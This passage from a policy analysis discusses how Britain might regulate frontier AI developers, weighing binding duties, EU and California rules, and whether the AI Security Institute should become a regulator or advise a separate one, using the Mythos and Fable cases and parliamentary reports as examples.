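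Companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. The frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025. A year later, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks, so on their figures at least four of the original 16 had none. Developers had made an earlier promise, at Bletchley, to let the government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that, as of late April 2024, three of the four major developers involved had not yet given AISI the agreed access.

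### Whether to make the promises binding

In his 2026 essay, Ritchie argues that Britain should "properly enforce" the Seoul principles and require testing before release. He fears that voluntary cooperation will fail when the country needs it most. As models become more dangerous, companies may have less reason to share them, partly because a company that learns of a new risk from official testers could face negligence claims if it does nothing.

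Compulsory testing could go well beyond what companies promised in Seoul, which was to assess the risks of their own models. They did not agree to have an independent body test every model before release, so if Ritchie wants independent tests, he is proposing a new duty. He also doesn't say how long the tests could take or whether a bad result would block a release. Unless it did, a company could find a serious danger in its model and release it anyway. Tests just before release also come too late for models that a company is already using internally.

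There are good reasons to be careful about turning the Seoul text into law. It was written as a set of promises, and a court would struggle with a word like "intolerable" if every company had defined it differently. The methods are also still changing. Anthropic revised its safety policy four more times between February and July 2026, and Williams and Freund warn the industry against settling too early on one approach.

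Making companies' promises legally binding could also lead them to promise less. If the law only required each company to follow its own framework, the easiest way to comply would be to write a weaker one. The law can avoid this by setting the same minimum for every developer it covers. Companies might still be more cautious about making new promises, in case Parliament made those binding too, but that is a smaller loss.

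The best evidence for binding rules comes from Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework. Its 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

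Anthropic kept its existing protections, so the change was less dramatic than it sounds. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. A footnote in the old commitment already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without similar ones. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit such limits than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

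Even so, the new policy is hard to reconcile with the commitment made in Seoul. In the government's summary, the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for what competitors were doing. Less than two years later, Anthropic, one of the most safety-minded signatories, had concluded that it could not make such a promise alone. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since called for outside evaluators and for a waiver from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety.

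This is a strong argument for regulation but only a moderate one for British regulation. Anthropic worries that a competitor could train and sell a dangerous model outside the UK, which a British law would not prevent.

### Duties already in force in the EU and California

Many of these duties are now mandatory in the EU, where rules for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers must evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and misuse. They must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing a model covered by the rules.

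Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In practice the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail.

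California's law, SB 53, focuses more on disclosure. Anthropic says the law requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and Williams and Freund add that developers must file risk reports every quarter. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks.

The chapter's three duties are similar to those in EU law, so a company that already complies with EU law would have little extra to do in Britain apart from dealing with another regulator. Most of the precautions would exist anyway, which limits what the duties would achieve. The main gain is that Britain would receive the information directly and could act on it without waiting for the EU.

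The compulsory testing Ritchie proposes would change more if the tests had to be independent. The EU requires developers to evaluate their own models, and the Commission may ask for access to check them, but it does not routinely test each model before release. A British requirement for independent tests of each model before release would be stricter than the EU rules and so more likely to drive companies away.

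## Who would enforce the law, and the AI Security Institute's powers

AISI is the obvious candidate to check that developers meet their duties, because it already tests their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it highly effective. They say its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that it attracts top technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

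The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't make a company do anything. The chapter leans towards leaving AISI without such powers and creating a separate regulator, while ControlAI would turn AISI into the regulator. Ministers have so far neither created a separate regulator nor given AISI that role.

### Legal status, access and the power to act

People often talk about "giving AISI powers" as if that were one decision, but Parliament would have at least three to make.

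An Act establishing AISI in law would make it harder for a future minister to close it or change its purpose. In 2025, Kyle changed its name just by announcing it. Such an Act would not, on its own, oblige any company to cooperate.

A right of access would require companies to submit their models for testing. Parliament could give this right to AISI, another regulator or a minister without changing AISI's status. The Act would also have to define "access", because asking a finished model questions, as any customer can, reveals much less than testing it with its safeguards removed.

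Another power would be to order a developer to fix, delay or withdraw a model in response to test findings. Ritchie points out that AISI can advise a developer and warn the government, but has no power to respond to a serious risk itself. If the law granted only a right of access, Britain might learn of a danger some weeks before the public did and still have no legal way to prevent it.

Of the three, legal status has had the most attention from ministers and would do the least to restrain a developer. The other two depend on who holds them:

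| Arrangement | Who can demand access to a model | Who can order a change or stop a release | What developers are likely to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI stays voluntary and advisory | Nobody | Nobody | Whatever suits them |
| AISI becomes the regulator | AISI | AISI | What the law requires, and perhaps little more |
| A separate regulator, with AISI as adviser | The regulator | The regulator | More with AISI, if they trust it to keep confidences |

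The chapter doesn't go into this much detail, so the last row is an interpretation of what its authors propose.

### Keeping AISI as an adviser

AISI has achieved a lot by relying on companies' goodwill. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. Companies that submit models get free expert testing and risk little, because AISI can't penalise them.

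An adviser can also have influence. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. The next day he quoted the letter to MPs and set out new principles for AI safety, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Ritchie fears that voluntary access will fail as models become more dangerous. As evidence, he notes that even AISI's evaluation of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, emphasised its increased capabilities as much as its risks. A developer might welcome such publicity, but not a test that could delay a launch.

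Some developers were slow to provide the access they had promised in 2023, but Anthropic did let AISI test Mythos, the kind of model that Ritchie expects companies to become reluctant to share. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI's way of working "has been under threat" because it relies on access before release. Because companies give this access voluntarily, the government can do little if they withdraw it.

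### Making AISI the regulator

ControlAI wants the AI Security Institute (AISI) to become an independent regulator under the science department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This arrangement is attractive because the people who discovered a danger could act on it at once, without having to persuade another organisation, and Britain would need only one team of specialists.

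The main argument against giving AISI enforcement powers is that it would find it harder to work with companies on the science of AI safety. Ritchie and colleagues take this argument from a 2024 paper by Mökander and others. Companies share a good deal of useful information informally. An engineer might mention that a safeguard keeps failing, or suggest a test that AISI hadn't thought of. If AISI could punish the company, its lawyers would probably want to check those conversations first. The company would still have to hand over whatever the law listed, but it might share nothing more.

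This problem is easy to exaggerate, since banks talk to their supervisors all the time. But they do so mainly because they have to, and no law could make a developer an enthusiastic research partner.

Ritchie and colleagues add that the argument for a separate regulator might be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. If AISI were the regulator, a dispute between the two governments over a fine could also end its research access. With a separate regulator, the research would be more likely to continue.

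ControlAI's other plans would make cooperation even harder. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and create powers to monitor and control AI. The enforcer would need to look for signs that a developer was breaking the ban, which would make their relationship more hostile than the chapter's three duties would.

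### A separate regulator

Under Ritchie and colleagues' preferred option, AISI would inform the work of an independent regulator. They compare this role to that of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body that gives organisations technical advice on cyber-attacks and leaves enforcement to regulators.

Separating the two bodies would not be enough to protect cooperation, because developers would treat them as one if AISI passed on everything it heard. In his 2026 essay, Ritchie therefore proposes strict limits on what the bodies can share. He says that Britain solved a similar problem in financial services decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to give confidential information to the Competition and Markets Authority or to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

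Ritchie's answer is good in principle, but he makes it sound easier than it is. Ofcom has little use for most of what AISI learns about weapons, whereas a frontier regulator would exist largely to find out about such things. He also doesn't say which arrangement in financial regulation he has in mind. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority coordinated poorly before the 2008 crisis, which is a warning about separation. Parliament later abolished the Authority and moved bank supervision into the Bank.

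If AISI found in a voluntary test that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer planned to release it the next week, a strict information barrier would prevent AISI from telling the one body able to stop the release. The law would need an exception for findings above a certain level of danger. Developers might then avoid voluntary tests for those dangers, so the regulator would also need the right to demand its own tests.

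The chapter's proposal that AISI inform the regulator is in slight tension with the essay's proposal to restrict what AISI can pass on. AISI could do both by sharing its methods and general findings freely but keeping most results about particular companies to itself.

Neither text deals with staffing. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, worried that British regulators had too few resources compared with the money major developers could spend, Computer Weekly reported. A new regulator would have to compete with those developers and AISI for experts. It could hire fewer staff by paying AISI to run its compulsory tests, provided companies knew beforehand which results would go to the regulator.

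The Tony Blair Institute said in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". But safety standards were still immature, and the think tank noted a debate over whether to act soon or wait for a later bill, perhaps with interim powers for ministers.

The separate regulator looks like the best of the three options, mainly because it adds enforcement without risking AISI's research relationships. But it would be slower and more expensive than ControlAI's plan, and a badly designed barrier could defeat its purpose.

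### What a regulator could have done about Mythos and Fable

Ritchie's main example of British weakness is Anthropic's handling of two models in 2026. By his account, one of them, Mythos, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor told banks to get ready for a major security event. Anthropic decided the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release. It set up Project Glasswing to choose which businesses would get early access so they could prepare their defences.

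American executives made those choices, after discussions with businesses such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple. AISI tested the model, but the British government had no formal influence over who received it.

Ritchie writes that the US government blocked non-Americans from using Fable after Anthropic had released it, and that Britain had no say and no recourse. Danny Kruger, a Reform UK politician, said the two incidents showed that "we in this country are irrelevant to the big decisions about AI".

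The Mythos case supports a regulator less clearly than Ritchie suggests. AISI already had access to the model and Anthropic had decided against a general release, so a right of access or a power to stop releases would have added little. However, Britain lacked a say in who got the model early.

Ritchie thinks a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made that decision, but he doesn't explain how a British body could have made it for an American company. The regulator would have needed the power to order Anthropic to supply the model to British hospitals and electricity companies, for example. If Anthropic had refused, the regulator could have threatened to keep the model out of Britain, but a ban would have hurt the organisations it was trying to help.

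The choice of regulator would still have made some difference. If AISI had been the regulator, the people asking for early access for British organisations would have known from their own tests what the model could do. A separate regulator would have had to get that information from AISI or Anthropic. Under either arrangement, someone would have had to explain Britain's position to Parliament, which would have been an improvement, though well short of control.

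None of the three arrangements would have prevented the block on Fable, because a British regulator with the power to keep models out of the country still can't make the American government let one in.

Emergency powers have the same limitation. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for powers such as an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology, which is the more relevant concern in Fable's case.

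### What the Commons committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI but said voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company disagrees with public testers about safety.

The committee's ten gaps cover much more than AISI, and they call for different kinds of law:

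- Britain lacks statutory powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Filling these gaps would require a public body with legal powers, or at least a minister with them.
- Developers face too few controls on training, containment and internal use. They don't have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models. Parliament could impose duties on all these points, but somebody would have to enforce them.
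- Britain also lacks definitions of acceptable harm, adequate ways for victims to get redress, and enough protection for whistleblowers. Parliament, ministers and the courts could do much of this work without a new regulator.

The MPs recommend action on every gap. They also insist that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That would allow an independent regulator to apply limits set by ministers, but not to set them itself. The report's summary doesn't name a body to enforce the new rules. It asks ministers for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

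Two months earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). It also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. That objection supports the chapter's case for duties on developers. The lack of coordination would need another remedy, because a regulator for a handful of frontier companies wouldn't coordinate the agencies that handle, for example, biased hiring software.

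Ministers still describe AISI as a research body. When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 Narayan told MPs that AISI's role was to build evidence about risks and inform government decisions. This matches the chapter's plan for AISI, but the regulator that the plan also needs is missing.

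### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has moved further on cyber-security. In May 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they had carried over from the previous parliamentary session, because frontier models had become so good at finding software flaws. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

The government says it wants to understand how cyber-security incidents involving AI occur and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would consult industry and set further rules in secondary legislation, which they make under powers in an Act. The government also proposed limiting international information-sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence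 alliance that includes the United States. That limit might reassure companies worried about who could see their secrets.

Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On this reading, the government would have very wide discretion to inspect companies and test their platforms.

Both accounts could be right, because a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. Officials investigating an attack by an AI agent may well need to examine the model behind it, even if the developer is in California. Much will depend on when the secondary legislation lets them use the power. The clause won't help them examine a dangerous model before release if they can act only after an incident. But if they can test models whenever they choose, Britain will have gained a right of access for cyber-security without creating a regulator or changing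 AISI's legal status.

Either way, ministers would hold the power, much as in the interim arrangement the Tony Blair Institute mentioned. A clause about cyber-security would also be a poor basis for dealing with biological weapons or chatbots that harm children.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that Parliament had passed the clause. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had promised to use evidence from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind to assess the bill's new protections, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It had also heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns.

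### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can also let outside evaluators in voluntarily. Burnham's new principles include independent checks by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs", human control, prompt reporting of incidents and the use of AI for good.

A voluntary arrangement of this kind would be a private substitute for a right of access. It might be better in some respects, because people working inside a company can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss. But the evaluators would have no legal power to stop a release, and the company could insist on limiting what they publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

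Burnham replied that the principles drew on conversations with leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. Developers may therefore be more willing to accept oversight than opponents of regulation assume, although supporting global guardrails is less of a burden for them than obeying a British regulator.

Six days later, Reynolds opposed making independent testing a legal requirement. His position is compatible with Burnham's only if the checks stay voluntary or become compulsory through an international agreement. While the checks are voluntary, an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn the company and perhaps the public, but nobody in Britain can order the company to withhold it.
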